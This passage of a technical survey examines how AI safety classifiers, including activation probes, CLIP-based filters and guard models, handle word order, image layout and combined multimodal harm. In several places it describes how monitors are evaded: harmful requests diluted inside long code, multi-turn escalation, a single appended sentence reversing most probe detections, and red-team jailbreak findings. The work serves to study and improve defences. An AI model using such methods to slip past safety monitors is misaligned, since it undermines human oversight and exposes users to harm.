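The ranking changes at ordinary lengths. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the five types of pooling, plus a version of attention whose weights depend on the token scores. Their probes were meant to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This differs from detecting harmful content, since a high-stakes request can be legitimate.

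The probes were trained on activations from Llama 3.3 70B over synthetic conversations, then tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health posts. The texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long. Probes that pooled activations with the mean or either version of attention did best, with only small differences between them, and probes that used the last token did worst. When training data was scarce, the mean did better than either version of attention. The maximum and the rolling means over 40-token windows came close to the best probes only on a set of doctor-patient dialogues.

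The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, and taking the maximum ignores most of them. In the doctor-patient dialogues, a few specific words may have been enough to tell.

Even short texts can dilute a signal. The attention probe gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The probe can also put too much weight on the wrong words. In one prompt, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attention probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model the researchers tested.

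Sadhu and colleagues varied the pooling in their compliance probe and got nearly the opposite ranking. Their texts had at most 512 tokens, and the figures are averages over twenty areas of regulation.

| Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

The rankings probably differ because the texts end differently. Sadhu and colleagues used a fixed format that ended with the description of the case, so the final activation could reflect the whole case. When they reordered the text to end with the rule, the AUROC fell to 0.668. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on several kinds of text that differed from the training data, and a conversation's last token may have little to do with what makes it high-stakes.

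Averaging over only the response tokens instead of all tokens raised the AUROC by 0.08, which suggests that dilution matters even below 512 tokens. If every text contains similar instructions, including them in the mean adds tokens that do little to distinguish one text from another.

A probe that relies on the last token is sensitive to small additions at the end of the text. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence there reversed 72.4% of the probe's correct detections of violations, but only 3.4% of a TF-IDF classifier's. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the start had almost no effect on the probe. In a different task, in which the probe ranked responses of about 1,000 tokens, a similar ending changed the scores about 22 times less.

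The probe also needs access to the last token. On a benchmark of longer cases, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. The typical case was longer than the probe could process, so the probe never received the end of it.

### Concentrated and spread-out signals

The best pooling depends on how much of the text carries the signal. Suppose m of the n tokens score d higher than the rest, and individual scores vary independently with standard deviation σ. The signal raises the mean by m · d / n, while random variation in the mean is σ / √n. The ratio of the two is

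R = m · d / (σ · √n)

If the harmful passage has a fixed length, m stays the same and R falls as the text grows. A passage of 50 tokens in a text four times as long has half the ratio. If the signal is spread over a fixed share f of the text, then m = f · n and the ratio becomes

R = f · d · √n / σ

The ratio now rises with length. Suppose a tenth of the tokens score one standard deviation higher than the rest. In a text of 100 tokens, R is 1, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 tokens, it is 10. The mean combines weak evidence from 1,000 tokens, while the maximum uses only one of them.

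This explains how the mean could be among the best methods in McKenzie and colleagues' tests but miss almost every long attack in Kramár and colleagues' tests. McKenzie and colleagues were detecting high stakes, which are often a property of the whole conversation. In Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, a short request was hidden in unrelated code. In a short prompt, the request makes up much of the text, so the mean, the maximum and the rolling means all receive a strong signal.

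Methods that use all the evidence therefore work better on short texts. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public classification tasks, such as judging ethical questions and sorting news by topic, with training and test data from the same sources. Plain attention had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both the rolling means and the sum of maxima. The differences are small, but protecting against dilution brought no benefit on these tasks.

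Some harm is spread across a text and also depends on its order. In the Gemini study, one set of attacks consisted of conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. The mean probe missed 63.32% of them, the selected probe with rolling means missed 26.25%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. A ten-token window can reflect earlier turns only through information that the activations have carried forward. The moving-average probe missed 5.41% of the attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security, so it mostly failed to distinguish them from the attacks.

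### Scoring a response as the model writes it

A probe that monitors outputs may have to decide before the response is complete, since the user could otherwise read harmful text before the filter stops it. Most pooling methods allow this. The maximum only has to remember the highest score so far, and rolling means only the highest window average and the last few scores. Kramár and colleagues showed that attention doesn't need the earlier activations either. For each head, the probe stores the weighted average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with weight e = exp(q · a_t) and score z_t, the probe updates both:

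Z ← Z + e

A ← A + (e / Z) · (z_t − A)

The computation for each new token is therefore the same however long the response is.

Training is harder because the labels usually apply to whole texts. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this problem when they built probes to score Claude Sonnet 4's outputs as the model wrote them. Suppose two responses start with the same 100 harmless tokens, but only one later becomes harmful. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so the shared tokens are labelled "harmful" in one response and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those tokens, although they are harmless.

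They made two changes. First, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that one stray token can't flag a response:

m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Second, they weighted the training errors. The loss, the number that training tries to minimise, is a sum over positions in the text:

loss = Σ w_t · error(m_t), with w_t = exp(m_t / τ) / Σ exp(m_u / τ)

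The error is large when m_t strongly contradicts the label. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. At τ = 1, a position with a score of +4 has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of one with a score of −4.

These weights affect the two classes differently. In a harmful response, the probe can score the harmless opening at −4 with almost no penalty, as long as it scores high once the harm appears. In a harmless response, any high score gets most of the weight and a large penalty. This matches how the filter is used, since a single flag stops the response. Weighting positions by the probe's confidence in either direction would also penalise a confident and correct "harmless" score at the start of a harmful response.

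The weighting resembles the version of attention in which McKenzie and colleagues derived the weights from the token scores. They used the weights to combine token scores into one score for the text, while Cunningham and colleagues used them only in training, to decide which errors matter. When the probe is in use, it replaces the sliding window with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of 16. In their tests, a response counted as caught if the classifier flagged it at any point, so each response was in effect judged by its highest smoothed score.

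The researchers tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Each change alone reduced the attacks' success rate, and both together reduced it most, to about 1.4% for a probe that used activations from all layers. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

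This is better evidence for output filters than the Gemini results, because the probe scored responses in the context of the conversation. But the researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and a maximum over 20,000 tokens has about 1/45 as many chances for a false alarm as one over 900,000.

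## Images whose harm lies in the arrangement

Suppose a picture shows a zookeeper in a cage with a lion while a child watches from outside. If the keeper and the child change places, the child is in the cage with the lion. A filter that only lists the contents would find a lion, a cage, a keeper and a child in both pictures.

### Bags of visual words

A picture isn't divided into words as a text is, so a program that makes a bag of patches must first build a vocabulary. In the traditional version, called a bag of visual words, the program describes each patch of the training images by a list of numbers, such as the strength of the edges in each direction. It then sorts the patches into perhaps 1,000 groups of similar ones, and each group serves as one visual word. To represent a new image, the program assigns each patch to the most similar group and counts the patches in each group, which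 gives a vector of 1,000 numbers.

The counts don't record where the patches were. On a three-by-three grid, for example, a letter T, a letter L and a plus sign each take five dark squares and four light ones, so a classifier that counts dark and light squares must give all three the same score. Larger patches preserve more of the layout, just as longer n-grams preserve more word order, but the vocabulary grows very quickly. There are 512 possible patches of nine squares if each square is dark or light, and capturing a letter that fills the picture requires a patch as large as the picture.

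Layout often makes little difference to naming objects. BagNet, a neural network from 2019, scores small patches of a photograph for every kind of object and averages the scores. Although this pooling is order-blind, BagNet did surprisingly well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled by object, as Tran and Rossetto (2025) note in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*. A patch showing a dog's nose is good evidence of a dog wherever the patch is. BagNet's accuracy is the visual equivalent of a lexical floor, so a high score on ImageNet doesn't show that a classifier uses layout.

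### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP, the network used by Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. CLIP measures how well a picture and a caption match by the similarity of their vectors. The image encoder also works with patches, but it adds the position of each patch and combines information across patches. It can therefore learn to represent layout if doing so lowers the training loss.

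Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, outline the training. CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and calculates the similarity S(i, j) of every picture i with every caption j. The loss for picture i is

loss = −log( exp(S(i, i)) / Σ exp(S(i, j)) )

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss is close to 0 if the picture's own caption scores far higher than the others. A second loss does the same for each caption and all the pictures.

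The other captions in the batch describe unrelated pictures. A model can pick "a horse eating grass" from captions about kitchens, trains and football matches just by recognising a horse. "Grass eating a horse" almost never appears in the batch, so giving both word orders the same score almost never raises the loss. If the swapped caption were in the batch with the same score, the fraction in the formula could not exceed 1/2, and the loss could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Tran and Rossetto cite evidence that training on a bag-of-words signal can produce strong image classifiers.

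Two tests from 2022 showed the consequences. In each example of Winoground, a model must match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in different orders. According to Tran and Rossetto, models like CLIP did only slightly better than chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger benchmark, ARO, and concluded that CLIP often behaves like a bag-of-words model. In one part of ARO, the model must choose which of two captions fits a picture, and the captions differ only in who does what to whom. Li and colleagues report that CLIP was right 58.7% of the time on this part, compared with 50% for guessing.

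Search engines built on CLIP show the same pattern. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 video searches over about a million frames with seven versions of CLIP. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the results more than shuffling the words did.

Li and colleagues tried to repair CLIP without using swapped captions. They hid the words for attributes and relations in each caption, along with the matching regions of the picture, and trained the model to fill in the words from the picture and the regions from the caption. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 58.7% to 73.1%. On What's-up, which tests where objects are relative to each other, accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 43.2%, and guessing would score 41.7%. A repair that helps a model recognize who does what may therefore do almost nothing to help it recognize how objects are laid out.

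### Which colour belongs to which object

A model that can't distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle" has failed to bind each colour to its object. CLIP's encoders may lose this information, or it may be lost when CLIP compares the image and text vectors. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested these two explanations in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*.

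The researchers used artificial pictures of two coloured objects. First, they had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Then they trained a linear probe for each kind of object to predict its colour from either the picture's vector or the caption's vector alone. The test used combinations of colours and objects that were not in the probes' training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

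| Pictures | CLIP choosing a caption | Probe on the picture's vector | Probe on the caption's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 58 | 96 | 100 |
| Animals, colour linked to position | 53 | 99 | 99 |
| Animals, colour independent of position | 50 | 95 | 100 |

CLIP's caption choices were close to chance, but each vector alone contained almost all the information about which colour belonged to which object.

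For comparison, the researchers trained encoders to identify which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for pictures of shapes and 85% for their captions. Probes on a true bag of colours would reach only about 56%, because it would contain both colours but not which object had which, leaving the probes at chance unless both objects had the same colour. The comparison encoders therefore captured some binding, especially for captions, so the gap between them and CLIP understates how far CLIP is from a bag of colours.

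Binding gets harder in crowded pictures. As the number of shapes increased to ten, the probes' accuracy on pictures fell from about 90% to about 60%, while on captions it stayed above 80%. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy was above 80% with up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding, because exact counts of red objects and cubes would also solve the task. When the red sphere is present, there is one more red object than there are cubes.

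Because the information is in both vectors, a small change to the comparison can recover most of it. CLIP normally multiplies the picture's vector v by the caption's vector t. Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix A:

similarity = v · (A t)

They trained only the matrix A, using batches that also contained captions with swapped colours. For the shapes and animals, the matrix has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to between 94 and 97% on the three sets of pictures. A developer with a database of image vectors could start using the matrix without recomputing any of the vectors.

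The gains were smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on ARO rose from 63% to 82% for relations and from 63% to 69% for attributes. (The starting score for relations was higher than the one Li and colleagues report.) The repaired version was also slightly worse at recognising single objects. Tran and Rossetto cite a theoretical result that may be relevant: one shared set of vectors can't fully represent any two of basic descriptions, attributes, spatial relations and negation. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that training on swapped captions can make models oversensitive, so that they wrongly rank captions that mean the same thing.

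A CLIP-based filter that compares a picture with written descriptions of unsafe scenes may confuse who or what has which attribute. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's picture vectors could avoid this error, although the experiments used colours rather than harmful content.

### Where one object is relative to another

The colour results don't extend to spatial relations. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested how well CLIP's caption vectors preserve a single word. They trained a linear probe on ordinary captions to identify either a colour or a spatial relation. They then changed that word, for instance from "a cup is on a table" to "a cup is beneath a table", and checked whether the probe identified the new one. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share expected from guessing, which is 1/12 for colours and 1/16 for relations.

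| Changed word | CLIP's caption vector | Bag of words | Share of the bag-of-words score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.312 | 0.332 | 94% |
| Spatial relation | 0.070 | 0.372 | 19% |

The bag of words does well because the changed word is in the caption, so the experiment measures how much information CLIP loses, not whether it uses word order. CLIP's vector retained most of the information that word counts contain about colour, but less than a fifth of what they contain about spatial relations.

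Part of the loss comes from the length of the captions, which had up to five sentences. When the researchers kept only the sentence with the changed word, CLIP retained 98% of the bag-of-words score for colours and 52% for relations. A larger version of CLIP did no better on the full captions.

Most of the loss occurs when the encoder combines the words into one vector. A probe on the activations at the changed word scored 0.930 for relations, close to the maximum of 0.938. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave only 0.093, so replacing CLIP's last-token vector with a mean doesn't solve the problem.

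To test word order directly, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in 1,280 one-sentence captions, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". A probe on CLIP's vectors distinguished the original captions from the swapped ones 57.4% of the time, while a bag of words can't do better than 50%. Even this small advantage may partly reflect plausibility, since the original captions tend to describe more common scenes.

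A matrix like the one Koishigarina and colleagues used can only recover information that the vector still contains. It worked for colours, but much less information remains about spatial relations in longer captions. The improvement on ARO's relations, from 63% to 82%, doesn't contradict this. Garg and Shani cite evidence that language patterns alone can identify the wrong captions in earlier benchmarks, so a model can reject many of them without using the picture.

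These probes tested only the text encoder, and image vectors may preserve layout better. But a filter that compares pictures with captions needs layout information in both the image and text vectors. In Garg and Shani's test, the picture matched its original caption better than a caption with a wrong spatial relation in only 34% of cases.

### Hateful messages formed by a scene

In some generated pictures, the parts of an ordinary scene, such as trees or buildings, together form a word or symbol that is visible from a distance. Each part is harmless by itself, and the message would disappear if the parts were rearranged. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters can detect hateful messages of this kind.

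The test set has 1,571 pictures in which annotators could recognise the message. The 62 messages were 23 slurs and hateful phrases and 39 images of symbols. The annotators noticed the message at once in 1,031 pictures. In the other 540, they saw it only after the researchers blurred or shrank the picture.

Qu and colleagues tested six classifiers on these pictures and on plain images of the same 62 messages. The table shows the percentage each classifier flagged.

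| Classifier | Plain slurs | Hidden slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft, image service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

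Q16 did best, but it also flagged 17% of similar pictures that contained only a harmless digit. Its detection rates for hidden messages were 4 and 8 percentage points higher than this false-positive rate. The four commercial services missed most of the plain messages too, so the arrangement explains only part of their failure.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, were better at recognising plain messages. GPT-4o flagged all of them, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers had used it to select the messages. On hidden messages, the best of the nine models, LLaVA-Next, scored only 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols. GPT-4o flagged about 3% when it had to answer without written reasoning.

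The models failed to see the hidden shape, not just its hateful meaning. When Qu and colleagues asked them what was hidden in 260 pictures that contained a digit, the best model, Gemini 2, named the right digit in 9.5% of them. CLIP had a similar problem. Its vectors for the hateful pictures clustered by scene, regardless of the message, and were more similar to descriptions of the scene than to the message.

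Blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised Q16's detection rate from 21% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 3% to 70%. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the large shapes where they were, so both models could use the arrangement once there was less detail. They therefore belong in grade 4, with the models that can use order but often don't. A strict bag of small patches would gain nothing from blurring, because it would still confuse a T with an L.

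Telling models to imagine the blurring didn't work. Given one set of instructions to blur the picture, shrink it, increase the contrast and then look for a pattern, GPT-4o flagged only 0.4% of the hidden messages.

The gain from real blurring is hard to assess because the researchers don't report how many harmless pictures the models flag once blurred. Blurring also makes harmless hidden content, such as a digit or an innocent word, more visible. A developer who adds this step should measure false alarms on blurred pictures before relying on the 82%.

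Training a classifier for the task also helped. Qu and colleagues combined the hateful pictures with about 1,500 similar ones containing harmless shapes or words, such as digits and chairs. A linear classifier on CLIP's unchanged vectors was right 62.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining all of CLIP worked best, reaching 93.8%. Hidden shapes therefore seem much harder to read from CLIP's image vectors than the colours of two objects are.

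The harmless pictures also contained hidden shapes, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that something was hidden. But the paper doesn't describe keeping any message out of the training data, so the classifier may have learned these particular 62 messages. The researchers warn that the dataset may be too small for training.

The newest vision-language models in this test were GPT-4o and Gemini 2, and later models may do better. The digit test is a simple way to check them, since it needs no hateful material.

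### Harmless pictures that are harmful together

A user can also receive several pictures at once. Scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down are each unremarkable, but together they suggest an overdose. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,434 sets of this kind and as many harmless ones for *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. The harmful sets cover seven risks, including self-harm, violence, drugs and weapons, and financial crime.

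The researchers built their own detector, MiShield, by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,294 sets. They trained it to write three sentences before its verdict. The first names the important people, objects and actions, the second describes how they are connected across the pictures, and the third states a conclusion about safety. A larger model wrote the example sentences for this training.

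The table shows the results on the 574 sets not used for training. OpenAI's moderation service received the pictures joined into one image.

| Detector | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 45.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4, pictures joined | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
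| InternVL3-8B | 80.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught slightly more harmful sets than MiShield but flagged more than three times as many harmless ones. GPT-5.4 caught fewer harmful sets and flagged more harmless ones when the pictures were joined, so part of the moderation service's low score may also come from the joined format.

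The pills, the bottle and the man suggest an overdose in any order, so the harm depends mostly on the combination, and order-blindness alone does not explain these misses. A filter that scores each picture separately and takes the highest score will miss the harm, but an order-blind classifier with a non-linear function could catch it from a list of the objects. In some sets, the harm may still depend on the order of the pictures or on the arrangement inside one of them. A developer could check whether order matters by shuffling the pictures in each set and scoring them again.

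Training Qwen3-VL-8B to produce MiShield raised its overall accuracy from 70.6% to 91.1%, so its original design could already handle most of these cases. Some of the gain could come from the style of the data, since image generators produced most of the harmful sets, and a detector could use the difference if the harmless sets came from other sources. In a separate test on types of harm absent from training, MiShield still had the highest accuracy, which suggests that it had learned more than the topics in its training data.

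The benefit of describing the relations between pictures is less clear. The full detector was 91.1% accurate. When the researchers trained it without the sentence about objects, accuracy fell to 88.0%. Without the sentence about relations, it fell only to 90.1%, a difference of six sets out of 574.

Even this comparison is uncertain. According to the paper, the experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model, but the 91.1% comes from the 8-billion-parameter model. In another table, the smaller model scores 87.6% with all the sentences, which is lower than any of the versions with a sentence missing. The results are good evidence that training on such sets helps, but they only weakly support the claim that the sentence about relations contributes to the improvement.

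The remaining errors include both false positives and false negatives. MiShield sometimes misinterpreted a combination of harmless objects as evidence of illegal trade or hidden explosives. In other cases, it misinterpreted a harmful set as innocent, for instance by treating pills and a digital scale as sweets and their packaging. GPT-5.4 made similar mistakes, such as classifying tickets, cash and handwritten notes as an illegal sale, although they were consistent with an exchange between collectors.

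The false alarms would be a problem on real traffic. If one set in 1,000 were harmful, MiShield would flag more than 100 harmless sets for every harmful one it caught. Its false-alarm rate on everyday pictures may be lower, because Lv and colleagues chose the harmless sets partly to test whether detectors would detect connections that aren't there.

### Pictures with text

Memes and advertisements combine a picture with words, and the harm can depend on both. For example, two captions and two pictures can form four posts:

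| | A refugee family | An arson attack on a refugee hostel |
|---|---|---|
| "We need more of this" | harmless | hateful |
| "We need less of this" | hateful | harmless |

This is the crossed pattern from the benchmark of rules and scenarios, so a filter that adds separate scores for the picture and the caption can't get all four posts right. The filter has to evaluate the picture and the caption together, but it doesn't need more information about layout.

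Facebook, now Meta, drew attention to this problem in 2020 with its Hateful Memes challenge, in which models had to classify memes from the picture and the text. In *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count the challenge's dataset among those that mostly contain overt harm, which is recognisable from the picture or the text alone. They built a harder collection, the Covert Toxic Dataset, with 2,122 pairs of pictures and texts that language models and an image generator produced and people checked. OpenAI's moderation service scored the pictures and texts separately on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.0029 for the pictures and 0.0001 for the texts.

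In one example, a picture of white powder appears with contact details, which together suggest that someone is selling drugs. Wu and colleagues detect such combinations with a language model, which lists ideas related to the powder, such as flour or cocaine, and then ideas related to those. It does the same for the text. The program then pairs each idea from the picture with each idea from the text, and flags the post if any pair is known to be harmful.

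Each association has a probability, which the program uses to measure how well the harm is hidden:

covertness = 1 − p · q

The probability that the picture suggests its half of the harmful pair is p, and the corresponding probability for the text is q. If the powder suggests cocaine with probability 0.2 and the contact details suggest a seller with probability 0.3, the covertness is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94.

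The search for harmful pairings is order-blind because it compares two collections of ideas and ignores where anything appears in the picture or the text. Wu and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on both overt and covert harm, which supports the view that much of this harm depends on which ideas are combined rather than how they are arranged.

The main risk of such a method is false alarms. The program allows up to six associations for each idea and repeats the step several times, which can produce hundreds of ideas on each side and tens of thousands of pairings. Among that many, a harmless post can easily contain one that looks harmful. A bakery's advertisement might also show white powder next to a phone number.

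## Choosing a classifier that reads order

A filter that fails on minimal pairs needs to be replaced with a classifier whose score can change with word order. The candidates differ mainly in how far apart two words can be and still affect the score together, and in how much computation that takes.

| Option | Order it can represent | Compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer n-grams | inside runs of n words | lowest | learns nothing about unseen runs |
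| Convolutional network | inside short runs, plus rough position | low | can't link distant words |
| Fine-tuned transformer encoder | across the whole input | moderate | depends on labelled data |
| Guard model | across the whole input | moderate to high | may rely on shortcuts |
| Prompted language model that reasons | any relation it can work out in writing | highest | too slow to check everything |

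The developer also has to decide whether the classifier scores the response alone or together with the request, since most of these classifiers can do either.

### N-grams and convolutional networks

Adding longer n-grams is the smallest change to an order-blind filter, but their weights don't carry over to similar phrases. A convolutional network avoids this by sliding small detectors over the text. Each detector adds up weights for particular words in particular positions.

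Suppose a detector for satisfied customers looks at three words at a time. It adds 1 if the first is "am", adds 1 if the third is "satisfied", subtracts 2 if the second is "not", and always subtracts 1. Negative totals count as 0. "Am entirely satisfied" then scores 1, even if that phrase never occurred in training. "Am not satisfied" and "satisfied am entirely" both score 0.

*Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Johnson and Zhang, 2015) compares convolutional networks with linear classifiers. One version of the network keeps the order of the words within each run of consecutive words, and the other treats each run as a small bag of words. The table shows the error rates in percent.

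| Classifier | Film reviews | Electronics reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single words | 11.36 | 11.71 | 10.76 |
| Linear, runs of up to three words | 9.42 | 8.71 | 10.69 |
| Same runs, reweighted with naive Bayes | 8.13 | 8.11 | 13.97 |
| Convolutional, order ignored inside runs | 8.66 | 8.39 | 9.33 |
| Convolutional, order kept | 8.39 | 7.64 | 9.96 |

Word order helped in judging whether a review was positive, but not in sorting news into 55 topics. The best network on the news task used runs of 20 words and ignored the order of the words within each run. A filter for a forbidden topic may therefore gain little from using word order.

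The standard linear classifier made little use of its trigrams. Only four of its 100 most heavily weighted features for electronics reviews were trigrams. Reweighting the n-grams let the linear classifier beat both of these networks on film reviews, although it did worst on news. A developer with little computing power should try reweighting before moving to a network.

Convolution doesn't remove the limits of short runs. The review networks used runs of three words and kept only each detector's highest score, so two procedures with the same set of three-word runs would get the same score. Longer runs need more weights. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, a detector that keeps order needs 90,000 weights for three words and 600,000 for twenty. For news, Johnson and Zhang divided each article into ten parts and pooled each part separately, which preserves rough position. That could show that a warning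 comes near the end of a text, but not which step it refers to.

### Fine-tuned transformer encoders

A transformer lets distant words affect each other directly. In an encoder such as BERT, each word can affect the words before and after it, so a rejection at the end of a sentence can change the features of an insult at the start.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of tasks and possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the text. A special marker precedes each label. The encoder processes the whole input together, and a small network turns the activation at each marker into a score for that label. One pass therefore gives an overall verdict and a verdict for each of 14 kinds of harm.

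The encoder is much faster than guard models that write out their verdicts. On an A100 graphics processor, it took 26 milliseconds for a text of 64 tokens and 73 milliseconds for one of 1,024. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486 milliseconds. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took only 85 milliseconds for the short text because it writes a single word, so the length of the verdict can affect speed more than the size of the model.

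On four benchmarks of responses, the encoder's average F1 was 82.7 and Qwen3Guard's was 84.1. (F1 scores from here on are percentages.) The averages are close only because the encoder led by 14 points on SafeRLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. On the other three benchmarks, the encoder averaged 82.1 and Qwen3Guard averaged 88.6.

Its weakest result was 74.3 on responses to XSTest, the benchmark with questions that sound alarming but are harmless, where Qwen3Guard scored 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the unsolved problems. So even an encoder that can relate every word to every other may still react to individual words regardless of their context.

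### Guard models and their scores on responses

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares its guard model's results with those published for most current open guard models. The table shows F1 on responses from XSTest and WildGuardTest, and the average over six benchmarks. WildGuardTest includes many adversarial prompts.

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of six |
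|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| OmniGuard | 7 | 85.1 | 72.1 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
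| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

Model size is a poor guide to average score. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest average although it is the second-largest model in the table, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen has the same average as the 4-billion-parameter version shown here. None of the six benchmarks isolates word order, so a high average doesn't show that a guard would pass a test on minimal pairs.

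HaloGuard's top ranking needs particular caution because Lenin and colleagues used its errors on these same benchmarks to design part of its training data, and also chose its thresholds on them. They did remove test items and near-duplicates from the training data. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and testing on the other lowered the average only to 83.3, but this check doesn't measure any advantage gained from studying the errors. HaloGuard also missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

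Small differences between the other guards also mean little. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an earlier version of their guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to disagreements about what should count as harmful.

The choice may depend on features other than accuracy. *TRACE*, a 2026 benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists which guards explain their verdicts and which accept developer-defined categories of harm. Qwen3Guard does neither, while YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, does both and comes in sizes of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

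Guards also differ in when they classify a response. Most need the complete response, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard score every token as the model writes it. HaloGuard stops a response if one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens reach 0.70. HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when 64 responses run at once on an H100.

Early decisions can be less accurate when meaning depends on what comes later. A streaming guard that stops at "cyclists are rude" misses the words that reject the insult. The streaming versions of Qwen3Guard scored 2.5 to 3.1 points below the versions of the same size that judge complete responses. Part of this gap may come from differences in training, but a developer who can wait for the whole response probably should.

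### Reading the response together with the request

A classifier that reads a whole response in order can still miss harm that is visible only in context. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate input and output classifiers with what they call an exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then the request and response together as the response grows.

Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. All were high-risk, and each got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

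These 15 events are too few for a firm comparison. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, queries to the exchange classifier would have accounted for about 3.7 of the 15 on average, and for two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time.

The two systems also differed in ways other than context. The exchange classifier scored responses with a larger language model than the old output classifier used, which made the system about 50% more expensive, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The specific failures that Cunningham and colleagues observed are therefore stronger evidence for including the request than these counts are. A classifier can't judge a response such as "Yes, mix them in equal parts" without seeing the question.

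### Why training on minimal pairs matters

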